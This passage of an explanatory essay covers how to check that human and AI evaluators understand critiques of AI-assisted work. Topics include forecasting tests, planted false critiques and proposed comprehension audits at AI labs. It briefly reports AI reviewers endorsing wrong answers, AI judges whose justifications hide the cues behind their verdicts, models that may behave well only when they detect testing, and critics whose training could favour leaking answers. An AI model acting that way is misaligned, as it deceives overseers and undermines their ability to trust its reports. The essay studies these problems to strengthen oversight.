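On questions with added facts, the explanations helped people most but barely helped the stronger AI judge, which had already predicted most of the answers correctly. A researcher who used only those questions would conclude that the explanations were useless to that judge, though they would look very helpful with a different set. On questions that changed an assumption, people did worse than chance even after reading the explanation, which often omitted the changed condition.

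Hong and Roth also measured how often the AI judges predicted that the model would repeat its first answer. Explanations usually made this prediction less common. For GPT-4's explanations, the reduction was often largest where the first answer had been wrong, reaching about 30 percentage points on some sets of questions. It was smaller and less consistent for the other two models' explanations. Always predicting a repeat would have been right between 47% and 65% of the time, depending on the type of follow-up. A tester therefore needs enough cases where the answer changes, because otherwise someone who has learned nothing from the explanation can still do fairly well.

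Participants' written reasons showed how an explanation can mislead. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, although the comparison didn't answer the follow-up question. Hong and Roth describe cases like this in which people abandoned a correct prediction because of a plausible detail.

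The AI judges were also poor substitutes for people. They agreed with the human judges' predictions only about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce agreement about half the time.

### Newer models and AI predictors

The models in that experiment are several generations old. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 newer ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and five other AI models predicted their answers about similar patients. To allow for easy questions, the researchers divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

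(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, they have improved by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30% of the possible improvement. The 18 models' explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer worked almost as well, so most of the benefit did not depend on a model's special knowledge of itself.

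Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a self-driving car, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, killing the four men. A reader could have understood the explanation and still predicted the wrong choice, so a failed prediction doesn't always mean the reader misunderstood.

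Success can be equally misleading, because predictors may do well without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had AI models predict how a classifier would label pieces of text. On several sets of texts, the models were right more than 70% of the time with only a description of the task and the names of the categories. The classifier had mislabelled half the texts, so the models must have made many of the same mistakes. Mayne and colleagues guard against this by subtracting the accuracy that predictors reach without explanations. A tester could likewise ask evaluators for a forecast before and after they read a critique. The change would suggest what they had learned from it, and the second forecast would show how well they could now predict the work's behaviour.

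### Forecasting how the criticised work will behave

A forecast about the work itself has the advantage that an experiment can settle it. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses such forecasts to test explanations of AI models' mistakes. In one case, a model described a short function in a program as returning numbers from 2 to 9, when it returned numbers from 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. If so, renaming them "a" and "b" should prevent the mistake. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the new ones.

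The scan critique allows similar experiments. Before the team reruns anything, the tester asks Rosa, who understood the critique, and Karl, who didn't, to estimate the probability of each of three results. The forecasts and outcomes below are invented.

| Rerun | Possible result | Rosa | Karl | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the 1,000 scans so that each patient's scans stay together | Accuracy is at least 5 points below 92% | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes |
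| Delete names and patient numbers, then split the scans at random again | Accuracy stays within 5 points of 92% | 0.8 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Keep one scan per patient, split at random, then split again by patient | The split by patient scores at least 5 points lower than the random split | 0.3 | 0.9 | No |

Both expect accuracy to fall in the first rerun, since the critique clearly implies that 92% is too high. In the second, Rosa expects little change because the classifier can still recognise patients from the images, though she allows that it may also have been using the patient numbers. Karl assumes that removing the names stops the classifier from recognising anyone.

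The third rerun is the most revealing because each patient has only one scan, which makes splitting by patient the same as splitting at random. Karl has learned that splitting by patient lowers the score, so he expects a drop here too. Rosa knows there is no reason for a difference, but the test set now has only 40 scans, so a five-point drop is a matter of two scans and could easily happen by luck. She therefore puts its probability at 0.3. If the team averaged the results over many splits, she could put it close to zero.

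The tester should compare the classifier's accuracy under the two kinds of split within the smaller set of scans, rather than comparing it with the original 92%. The classifier now learns from only 160 scans instead of 800, so its accuracy would probably fall even if sharing patients had never helped it. Someone who knew only that classifiers need plenty of data could predict that fall without understanding the critique.

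### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a set of probability forecasts was from what happened. Each outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. For Rosa's three forecasts it is

((0.9 − 1)² + (0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 3 = (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09) / 3 ≈ 0.047.

Someone with no idea of the outcome could always say 0.5 and score 0.25. Karl scores about 0.44, which is worse. Nearly all of his penalty comes from the second and third reruns. On the first alone, he and Rosa would have scored the same.

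The Brier score rewards people for stating the probability they believe. Suppose Rosa thinks an event is 80% likely. If she says 0.8, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. If she exaggerates and says 1, she will score 0 when she is right and 1 when she is wrong, for an expected score of 0.20. More generally, if she believes the probability is *p* and states *f*, her expected score is

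*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²,

which is lowest when *f* equals *p*.

Three forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster. Someone who picked 0 or 1 at random for each event would have a one in eight chance of a perfect score, which would beat Rosa's. Forecasts about the same study also tend to succeed or fail together, so a few reruns from each of many studies make a better test than many reruns of one.

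An unexpected outcome can also give a poor score to someone who understood the critique. Suppose the classifier had scored 91% when the team split the scans by patient. The critique would still be right that the original split was unsound, but sharing patients would have made little difference to the score. Rosa's first forecast would receive a penalty of 0.81, even though she had followed the reasoning. The tester can reduce this problem by asking her separately which way accuracy should move if the critique is right and how much she expects it to change. The first answer is better evidence of whether she understands the critique, because the second also depends on how well she knows this type of data and classifier.

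Karvonen and colleagues ask whether an edit will substantially change how often a model behaves in a certain way. To exclude borderline cases, they keep only edits that changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points or by at most 15. An investigator had thought the edits with little effect were promising enough to test, so someone who expects every plausible edit to matter will often be wrong. A tester could choose reruns of studies in the same way, using completed but unpublished reruns. The evaluator would also not have to wait for a result.

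Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that predicting an experiment's outcome has little point when anyone can run the experiment and observe the result. In the scan study, too, the team would learn more from the new accuracy figure than from Karl's forecast of it. But the forecast is useful as a test of Karl, who may later have to judge critiques of studies that are impractical to rerun.

### Keeping the result out of the critique

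The test fails if the critique already states the result. Suppose the critic had written, "When I split the data by patient, accuracy fell to 78%." Karl could copy this into his forecast and do as well as Rosa. Hase and Bansal point out the same mistake in three earlier studies, in which people predicted outputs that the explanations had revealed. They avoided it in their forward-simulation test by explaining one set of cases and testing people on another.

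An explanation can give away useful clues even when the exact answer is hidden. Poché and colleagues replaced the category names with labels such as "Class 0", so that AI predictors would have to learn from the explanations what each label meant. They then added a sham explanation that revealed which name belonged to which label but nothing about how the classifier worked. Predictors did better with the sham than with any of the real explanations of that kind. The researchers recommend including such a sham in every comparison. They also warn that blanking out the names would not fully solve the problem, because a synonym could reveal the same information.

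The original scan critique also gives away part of the answer, because it implies that accuracy will fall when no patients are shared. The first rerun is therefore a weak test even when the critique gives no number. The reruns with deleted names and single scans are better tests, since the critique mentions neither.

If a critic has already run the experiment, the result is often the best evidence that the critique is right, so the critic shouldn't have to withhold it from evaluators permanently. The tester can remove the result, collect the forecasts, and then show the result before the evaluator gives a verdict. If the critic has not run the experiment, it can submit its own forecast separately, so that the outcome tests both the critic and the evaluator.

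### Correct predictions from a wrong explanation

Someone can predict correctly without understanding why the prediction is right. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most likely but gave a faulty explanation. That explanation would have produced wrong answers for slightly different versions of the problem. The essay argues that when a model predicts well, scientists get the impression that they know the cause and then tend to stop looking for a better explanation.

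This could happen with the evaluator who thinks the classifier memorised the test scans. They would expect accuracy to fall when the team keeps each patient's scans together, to stay the same when the team deletes the names, and not to depend on the type of split when each patient has one scan. All three forecasts are right, so their Brier score could be as good as Rosa's.

The mistake would show in another rerun, with every duplicate image removed and the scans split at random again. This evaluator would expect accuracy to fall sharply, while Rosa would expect it to hardly change. As with Newton's dice, the wrong explanation gives a wrong answer only when the problem is changed in certain ways.

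Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, replies that scientific explanations are always incomplete, which alone doesn't make them illusions. Heck reserves the word "illusion" for cases such as scientists ignoring contrary evidence or not realising how limited their explanation is. But Heck agrees that a good fit to the data is not enough to show that a model is valid. Heck proposes testing explanations under new conditions, using precise predictions that could turn out to be wrong and writing those predictions down beforehand so that nobody can overlook a failure.

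As with transfer questions, the tester should therefore choose reruns for which the right explanation and a likely wrong one lead to different forecasts, and ask for a short reason with each forecast. If the third evaluator had written "because the test scans are in the training set", the tester would have seen the mistake without another rerun. This doesn't fully answer the essay's objection, because the tester still has to think of the wrong explanation first. Heck also accepts that no single method can guarantee an adequate explanation.

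### Flaws with no result to observe

Prediction tasks work poorly when a flaw rarely has any effect. Suppose a critic says that a program corrupts one file in 10,000. Even if the critic is right, a tester who runs it on 1,000 files has about a 90% chance of seeing no corruption. The tester would need about 30,000 files for a 95% chance of seeing the fault. A short test therefore gives almost no evidence about whether the critique is right or whether the evaluator has understood it, unless the critic has said what triggers the fault. In that case, the tester can create files with that trigger and ask the evaluator which ones the program will corrupt.

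Other effects appear too late to check before a decision is due. A critic might object that a two-year trial of a cancer drug was too short to detect relapses that usually happen after five years. An evaluator can make a forecast, but the regulator needs a verdict long before anyone can score that forecast. The tester could instead use an older trial with complete follow-up, but that would test whether the evaluator understands this type of flaw, not whether the flaw matters for the new drug.

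Some flaws have no measurable effect. A proof may contain an invalid step even though the theorem is true, so every numerical check of the theorem will succeed. If a study used patients' records without their consent, rerunning the analysis would give the same numbers. In an AI research example from Karvonen and colleagues, a critic suspects that a model behaved well only because it detected that it was being tested, without saying so. There may be no clean way to change only that factor and observe the result. For such flaws, the tester has to rely on the evaluator's explanation or on transfer questions, and someone has to write an answer key.

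## Whether a passed check makes the verdict more trustworthy

An organisation that tests whether an evaluator has understood a critique usually wants to know how far it can rely on the evaluator's verdict. The argument that a pass makes the verdict more trustworthy has three premises:

1. Whoever passes the check understands the flaw as the critique describes it.
2. Whoever understands the flaw can tell whether this piece of work has it.
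3. Whoever can tell gives a more accurate verdict.

Each premise is plausible but sometimes fails. If each held for 90% of the people who pass the check, independently of the others, all three would hold for only about 73% of them (0.9³). The rest might still reach the right verdict, because the critic is usually right, but passing the check would be no reason to trust their verdict.

### Passing without understanding

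Karl could pass by repeating an answer he has heard. Suppose the tester uses the speech study every week, and by the third week a colleague has told Karl that the answer is "yes, because one speaker's recordings usually share a diagnosis". Karl can now supply the step that the critique leaves out. When Rosa supplied that step, it was the best evidence that she had understood. The tester can prevent this by using new cases, but each case works only until evaluators start talking about it.

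The test may also be too narrow. If it uses only medical studies, it won't show whether an evaluator would spot the related flaw in the house-price study. The simplest solution is for the tester to record a pass on questions about shared patients as evidence only about critiques of shared patients.

Who writes and marks the test matters more. Specialists take a long time to write good look-alikes, while the AI model that wrote the critique could produce a dozen in seconds. But if the critic is mistaken, its answer key will repeat the mistake. For example, a critic that treats every random split as a flaw would mark Rosa wrong for clearing the study that has one scan per patient.

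A critic that writes the test knows the questions, so it can put the answers in the critique. This could happen without anyone intending it. If developers reward a critic when evaluators pass, training will favour critiques that contain the answers and questions that ask for them. Karl's scores would then rise even if he understood no more than before.

*Grading the Graders* (2026) describes similar failures in systems where one mechanism checks an AI model's reasoning. One verifier judged all 42 of its trial cases correctly, but failed in use because the model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems. In another failure, the condition to be verified was one that the model under test had declared itself. Similarly, a careful evaluator could answer all of a critic's questions correctly without learning whether the critique is true.

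People other than the critic should therefore write the answer key and mark the answers. They should base the key on the study, not the critique. If specialists are short of time, the critic could draft the questions. A specialist would then answer them without seeing the critic's key and add at least one question that the critic never sees.

### Why a test for people may not work for AI models

Some evaluators are AI models, and a test that works for people may not work for them. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. A short test can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand it in only a few ways. Let *R* be the correct rule for applying the concept and *H* the set of all rules, right and wrong, that people follow. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions on which *R* is the only rule in *H*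 that gives all the right answers.

Suppose the only mistakes people make about shared patients are the three wrong rules described earlier: that a study is flawed if it mentions repeated people, if its split is random, or if the same people are in both sets. Two of the six cases would then make a keystone set. The first two rules fail on the study with one scan per patient, and the third fails on the voice-command study, so anyone who answers both cases correctly must be following *R*.

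This reasoning works for AI models only if they misunderstand in the same ways as people. A model might get both cases right and then miss the flaw in a study that calls its patients "participants", a mistake no person would make. Mancoridis and colleagues call this false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding".

To measure it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The table shows how often the models then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

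| Task | What the model had to do | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether an example fits the concept | about 28% (guessing would give 50%) |
| Generate | Produce an example that meets set conditions | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% |

GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. Adding questions to the test helped only modestly. Models that had defined a concept and also classified several examples correctly did not do much better on ten further examples.

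The blog post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* points out that the researchers did not test any people. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding for them too. The post also objects that the published error rates are doubled, and halves them all. But the paper says only the classification rates in this table were scaled, so halving the other two probably makes the models look better than they were. The post's writer still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

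The seven models are several generations old, and no one seems to have repeated the benchmark on current ones. Related tests on newer models give mixed results. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character in a story knows with how well they use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one benchmark the gap ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points, and a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognition but 27.5% on application. The gap varied widely between models and benchmarks, and techniques such as step-by-step reasoning closed part of it.

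*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tests nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concludes that they respond to "how problems look, not what they require". None of them used extended reasoning, which an AI evaluator normally would, so the results may understate what they can do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the understanding that models show in use "real but uneven".

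Weak AI reviewers can fail more simply, by repeating the reasoning they are supposed to check. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had one model attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. Other models reviewed the solutions, and the solver could revise any they rejected. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, rejected only two of the 48 wrong solutions, and its reviews changed no final answers. It often restated the solution in polished language and declared it correct. In one case it endorsed an answer of 6 when the right answer was 133.

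Tanveer chose these transcripts as illustrations, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. The same model mostly returned empty reviews when given a longer prompt. A stronger reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, raised the number of correct answers to 64 without making any correct answer wrong. In a teach-back, an AI reviewer can earn marks for a fluent account of someone else's argument without having checked anything.

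An AI model's explanation may also leave out the real reason for its verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), researchers swapped superficial cues in the material AI judges were assessing. The judges' written justifications rarely mentioned the cues, even when swapping them had sharply changed the verdicts. A tester deciding whether to trust an AI evaluator should therefore give it many critiques already known to be right or wrong and count its mistakes. This is far easier with a model than with a person, because a model can judge thousands of critiques in a day.

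### Understanding a critique that is false

A person can perfectly understand a critique that makes a false claim about the work. According to one critique of the scan study, the team adjusted the brightness of every image using an average over both the training and test sets. But suppose the critic misread the code, and the program calculates the average from the 800 training scans and then applies it to all 1,000, which is the correct procedure.

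Rosa could pass every check on this critique. She could explain why the test set should not be used in the adjustment, spot the same mistake in a study that adjusts the loudness of recordings, and recognise that a similar study using only training data does not make it. But she will still accept the critique if she never opens the code. The questions specified which data each team had used, but to judge the critique she has to find that out herself.

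Such mistakes are realistic. Kim and colleagues traced most of AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms to three weaknesses, one of which was losing track of content across long papers and their supplementary files.

Rosa's understanding does help her if she looks, because she knows to find the line that calculates the average. Karl could open the same file and not know what to look for. The second premise is therefore much safer as the claim that whoever understands the flaw and checks the work can tell whether the flaw is there. Checking also requires access to the work and the ability to read it, and a comprehension test measures neither.

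An experiment with AI judges supports adding this condition. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve coding and logic problems and defend its answers to a weaker judge. In some rounds, a critic also told the judge whether it agreed. The critic clearly improved the judge's accuracy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge verified answers much less often when a critic was present. Because the critic's advantage and the judge's verification varied together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

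### Feeling sure of something false

Evaluators are unlikely to detect a false critique by how well they feel they understand it. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, showed 149 trainee primary teachers one of two videos about force, each just over two minutes long. The videos had the same design, narrator and examples. One correctly explained that a force makes an object accelerate. The other presented the common misconception that a moving object stores force and stops when the force runs out.

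Afterwards, the students rated how good the explanation was and how well they understood the topic. They also took a test in which each question had two correct options and two that fitted the misconception.

| | Misleading video | Correct video |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they had understood (1 is strongest, 5 weakest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| Correct options, before → after | 0.48 → 0.50 | 0.45 → 0.63 |
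| Misconception options, before → after | 0.34 → 0.65 | 0.33 → 0.35 |

The two groups felt equally sure they had understood. The last row also shows the effect of letting a mistaken critic write the answer key. If the maker of the misleading video had marked the test, the misled students would have scored 0.65 and the others 0.35. The students knew little physics, and the misconception fits everyday experience, so specialists reading a technical critique might be harder to mislead.

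People can also find an explanation helpful when it does little to help them spot errors. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge an AI model's answers to university entrance problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve. Participants were split into five groups of 25, and each group received a different kind of support. Each person saw four correct and four wrong answers.

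| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful for understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | not applicable |
| An argument that it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |

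People most often found the one-sided argument helpful, but they also accepted the most wrong answers with it. Palod and colleagues report that only people who saw arguments for and against an answer did clearly better on both right and wrong answers than people who saw no explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 11-point gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be chance. A critique is also a one-sided argument, so it would be worth testing whether evaluators judge it better when they also see the best case against it.

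Evaluators also can't count on finding out over time that a critic is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each discussion, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the reliable adviser 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, and the researchers concluded that a good record had made no difference.

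### Right about the flaw, wrong about the work

Suppose Rosa does check the code, and this time the critic is right that the average includes the test scans. She still has to decide how much the mistake matters. With a random split into 800 and 200 scans, the average over all 1,000 will typically differ from the training average by about 1.6% of the standard deviation in brightness. The team should fix the mistake, but it probably has almost no effect on the 92% score. An evaluator who understands the flaw could still reject a sound result because of it.

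AI reviewers encourage this error. Kim and colleagues found that an overly critical stance on minor issues was another main weakness.

Evaluators can also give a flaw too little weight. In the earlier comparison of experiment designs, the language models often named the flaw and then excused it. In *RAudit* (2026), which tests how models respond to critiques of their causal reasoning, one model agreed that people were gaming a metric but still called the policy based on it valid. Another acknowledged that it had the order of events wrong but kept its answer.

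Human reviewers' ratings don't always match their comments either. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial with a paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. Its four reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. An AI model that saw only their written critiques inferred ratings of 6, 8, 6 and 8, so at least one reviewer had judged the paper more harshly than their comments suggested. Four other people rated the paper from a single AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. They may have agreed more closely only because the shared critique anchored them.

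The work may also have flaws that no one has mentioned. If the scan team splits its data again by patient, Rosa will rightly say that the complaint about shared patients no longer applies. But if the team also stopped training when the test score was highest, the new score could still be too high. An evaluator who passes a test on one flaw may still miss another, and so may the critic. In Kim and colleagues' study, one AI reviewer raised only 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, and another human reviewer raised 25.8%.

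Someone who can tell whether the flaw is present will almost by definition give a better verdict on whether the critique is correct. But their verdict on the work as a whole also depends on how they weigh that flaw and on everything the critique left out. A form with a single "approve" button combines these verdicts, so passing a check on one flaw may seem to support a much broader judgment.

### Planted false critiques

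Testers can measure directly how well evaluators tell true critiques from false ones. They mix critiques known to be false with others known to be true, and count how often evaluators accept each kind. Tao and colleagues did this with suggestions for students' proposals.

We need to count both the false critiques an evaluator rejects and the sound ones they accept. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people listed uses for a paperclip with the help of AI suggestions, and half of the suggestions were impossible. The researchers measured over-reliance by the number of impossible suggestions in each person's list. This is reasonable, but someone who ignored every suggestion would get a perfect score. Similarly, an evaluator who rejected every critique would catch all the false ones but be useless, because they would also reject all the sound ones.

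The experiment closest to what a tester needs used an AI judge of teaching videos. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 videos on ten qualities. The participants then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which gave 26 usable planted errors. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors.

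Participants disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the correct ones. By the earlier arithmetic, the ratio between those rates, 4.4, is too low for checking to beat accepting everything from a good critic. Participants caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, so the overall rate depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

Participants revised only 21% of their own scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI judgment without acting on it. But participants had already scored each video alone, and if their score was right, they should have left it unchanged after seeing a planted error.

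A tester could find out whether a comprehension check is useful by giving planted critiques to people who passed it and people who failed it, then comparing how often each group accepts them. No one seems to have published such a comparison. The acceptance rates below are invented, and the last two columns assume, as before, that 86.2% of the critic's ordinary critiques are correct.

| Evaluator | Accepts true critiques | Accepts false critiques | Chance the critique is right if they accept it | Chance it is right if they reject it |
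|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 92% | 40% | 93% | 45% |
| Failed the check | 90% | 75% | 88% | 71% |
| Karl, who accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 86% | never rejects |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule. When an evaluator accepts a critique,

odds that it is right = (odds beforehand) × (share of true critiques accepted) / (share of false critiques accepted).

Before anyone judges the critique, the odds that it is right are 0.862/0.138, or about 6.2 to 1. If someone who passed the check accepts it, the odds are multiplied by 92/40, or 2.3, which gives about 14 to 1. Acceptance by someone who failed multiplies them by only 1.2. Karl's acceptance multiplies them by 1, so his verdict adds nothing. For rejections, the formula uses the shares rejected. A critique rejected by someone who passed still has a 45% chance of being right, so the organisation should get a second opinion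 before discarding it.

If the two groups had the same acceptance rates, the check would add nothing, however well designed its questions were. If the rates differed, understanding might still not be the reason, because careful people may be more likely both to pass and to open the code. The reason doesn't matter to an organisation that only wants to know whose verdicts to rely on, but it becomes important if the organisation then coaches everyone until they pass, since coaching may teach people the answers without making them more careful.

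The planted critiques have to resemble the critic's real mistakes, so the best source is probably a file of the critic's known mistakes. Different planted critiques also test different parts of the argument. The false claim about brightness tests whether evaluators look at the work. A complaint about shared patients in a study with one scan per patient tests whether they understand the flaw, and a true but trivial point presented as fatal tests whether they can judge how serious a flaw is. If planted critiques are too common, evaluators will become suspicious of every critique, and their results will no longer show how they normally behave.

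Evaluators also need to learn afterwards which critiques were false. After their experiment, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer gave a correct explanation to the students who had watched the misleading video. Telling evaluators the answers also gives them the feedback that people in the experiment by Jones and colleagues needed to distinguish a reliable adviser from an unreliable one.

### The argument that survives

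A narrower version of the opening argument is defensible. Suppose someone independent of the critic writes and marks the check, using new cases that include look-alikes. The evaluator passes and then compares the critique with the work itself. Suppose also that people who pass such checks accept fewer planted false critiques than people who fail, without rejecting many more true ones. The evaluator's verdict on whether this flaw is present then deserves more weight than it would without the pass. The argument doesn't extend to how serious the flaw is or whether the work has others. It also doesn't cover AI evaluators unless someone has tested them separately.

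Results on planted critiques provide most of the evidence about whether to trust an evaluator's verdicts, but a comprehension check can still help for two reasons. First, the results accumulate slowly, so the evaluator's error rate stays uncertain for a long time. If an evaluator accepts four of ten planted false critiques, their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Second, the rate is an average over many critiques. Rosa may accept few false critiques in general but misunderstand the one in front of her, and a check on that critique could reveal this before she gives her verdict.

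## Making approval depend on a comprehension check

An organisation can use a comprehension check to decide how much weight to give an evaluator's verdict, or it can refuse to count the verdict until the evaluator passes. Most current systems only require a person to approve or reject an AI model's output, which someone can do without understanding any of it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, calls this "a checkpoint, not a comprehension requirement".

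A requirement to pass the comprehension test has to cover rejections as well as approvals. Suppose the organisation tests evaluators only when they want to approve a study. Karl accepts every critique, so he rejects every study the critic faults and never has to take the test. Busy evaluators would soon learn that rejecting a study is quicker than approving it.

The most detailed proposal for mandatory checks concerns teams, and checking whether a team understands its own work is also different from checking whether one reader understands one critique. Rosa has to understand a single flaw that someone else has described, which a few questions about shared patients can test. A team that built something with AI help has to understand all of it, often without a critique to guide them, and perhaps no one member knows every part.

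### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people who are formally responsible for AI-assisted work must keep a minimum understanding of it, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Someone who meets this threshold can find errors in plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and refer the problem to someone else. Being good at one does not make up for being unable to do another.

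They propose periodically testing people without AI help, because people may have to act when the AI is wrong or unavailable. A programmer might diagnose a planted bug, and a doctor might review a patient's chart that contains deliberate errors. If people fail, the institution should change how they work with the AI, narrow their role or give the responsibility to someone who can exercise it. These checks test whether a person is fit for a role, so someone who passes could still approve a later result without understanding it.

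Lin and colleagues think oversight collapses suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. In routine work the AI makes up for gaps in people's understanding, so nobody notices them until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of such a collapse, and their graph is only a sketch. If oversight instead declines gradually, an institution can still set a pass mark, but it has to decide how much risk to accept. The paper leaves the pass mark and the content of the tests to each field.

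### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose a much more specific procedure for the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues fear that people there will keep approving work they no longer understand.

Their own data come from public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review each other's changes. For accounts that submit changes in bulk, which they looked at separately, the share of changes that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30%, or to about 40% in projects that were active throughout. People reviewed about 80% of other accounts' changes with no detected AI use, both in early 2024 and in mid-2026. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of the early 2024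 rate for these changes, and to 36% of it for changes with detected AI use. Reviewers may be paying less attention, or the extra code may need fewer comments per line, and the figures don't measure what reviewers understood.

An audit starts with one contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The auditors are experts who have spent time learning how the company works. They choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or seem to have received little attention. They study the code, results and records before telling the team about the audit. The meeting follows at short notice, so the team has too little time to learn what it hadn't understood. If the team doesn't meet the auditors in time, its contribution goes on hold until it does.

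The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam and lasts up to about 90 minutes. Team members explain what their work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers. They must also say if an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. The auditors can depart from their planned questions when an answer sounds rehearsed. In one fictional example in the paper, the team describes the overall design well, and only a follow-up question reveals its lack of understanding.

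The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and to know the results well. It doesn't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does when nobody in the field can. Errors of scientific judgment don't count as failures of comprehension, so a team can pass even if it has drawn the wrong conclusion.

The auditors give one of three grades:

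- **Pass:** for every question, at least one person could answer adequately.
- **Conditional pass:** the team has a gap in a less important area and must close it by a deadline.
- **Failure:** the team lacks a significant part of the understanding it needs. One critical gap is enough.

If a team fails the check, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap in its understanding. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases. The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause normally stays in force during the appeal. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, since a new examination would give the team more time to prepare.

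This is only a proposal, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledged in October 2026 that no one had real-world experience of such audits. They suggest a pilot of 22 audits with no binding consequences, in which two auditors grade separately and should agree on at least 90% of their ratings for each topic. They also point out that finding no gaps could mean either that the staff understand their work well or that the audit can't detect gaps. The auditors could help settle this by also examining a few people who had not worked on a contribution but had studied it for as long as the notice period allows. If those people passed, the audit would be measuring preparation.

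### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a sample of a company's work. Let *f* be the share of contributions that would fail an audit, and suppose the auditors choose *n* of them at random. Each audit has a 1 − *f* chance of ending without a failure. If the results are independent, the chance that none of the *n* audits finds one is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find at least one with probability *p*, the auditors need

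(1 − *f*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *p*.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *f*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*),

rounded up to a whole number. For *f* = 25% and *p* = 99%, this is 4.605/0.2877, or about 16.01, so the auditors need 17 audits. The table shows the number for other values.

| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
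|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
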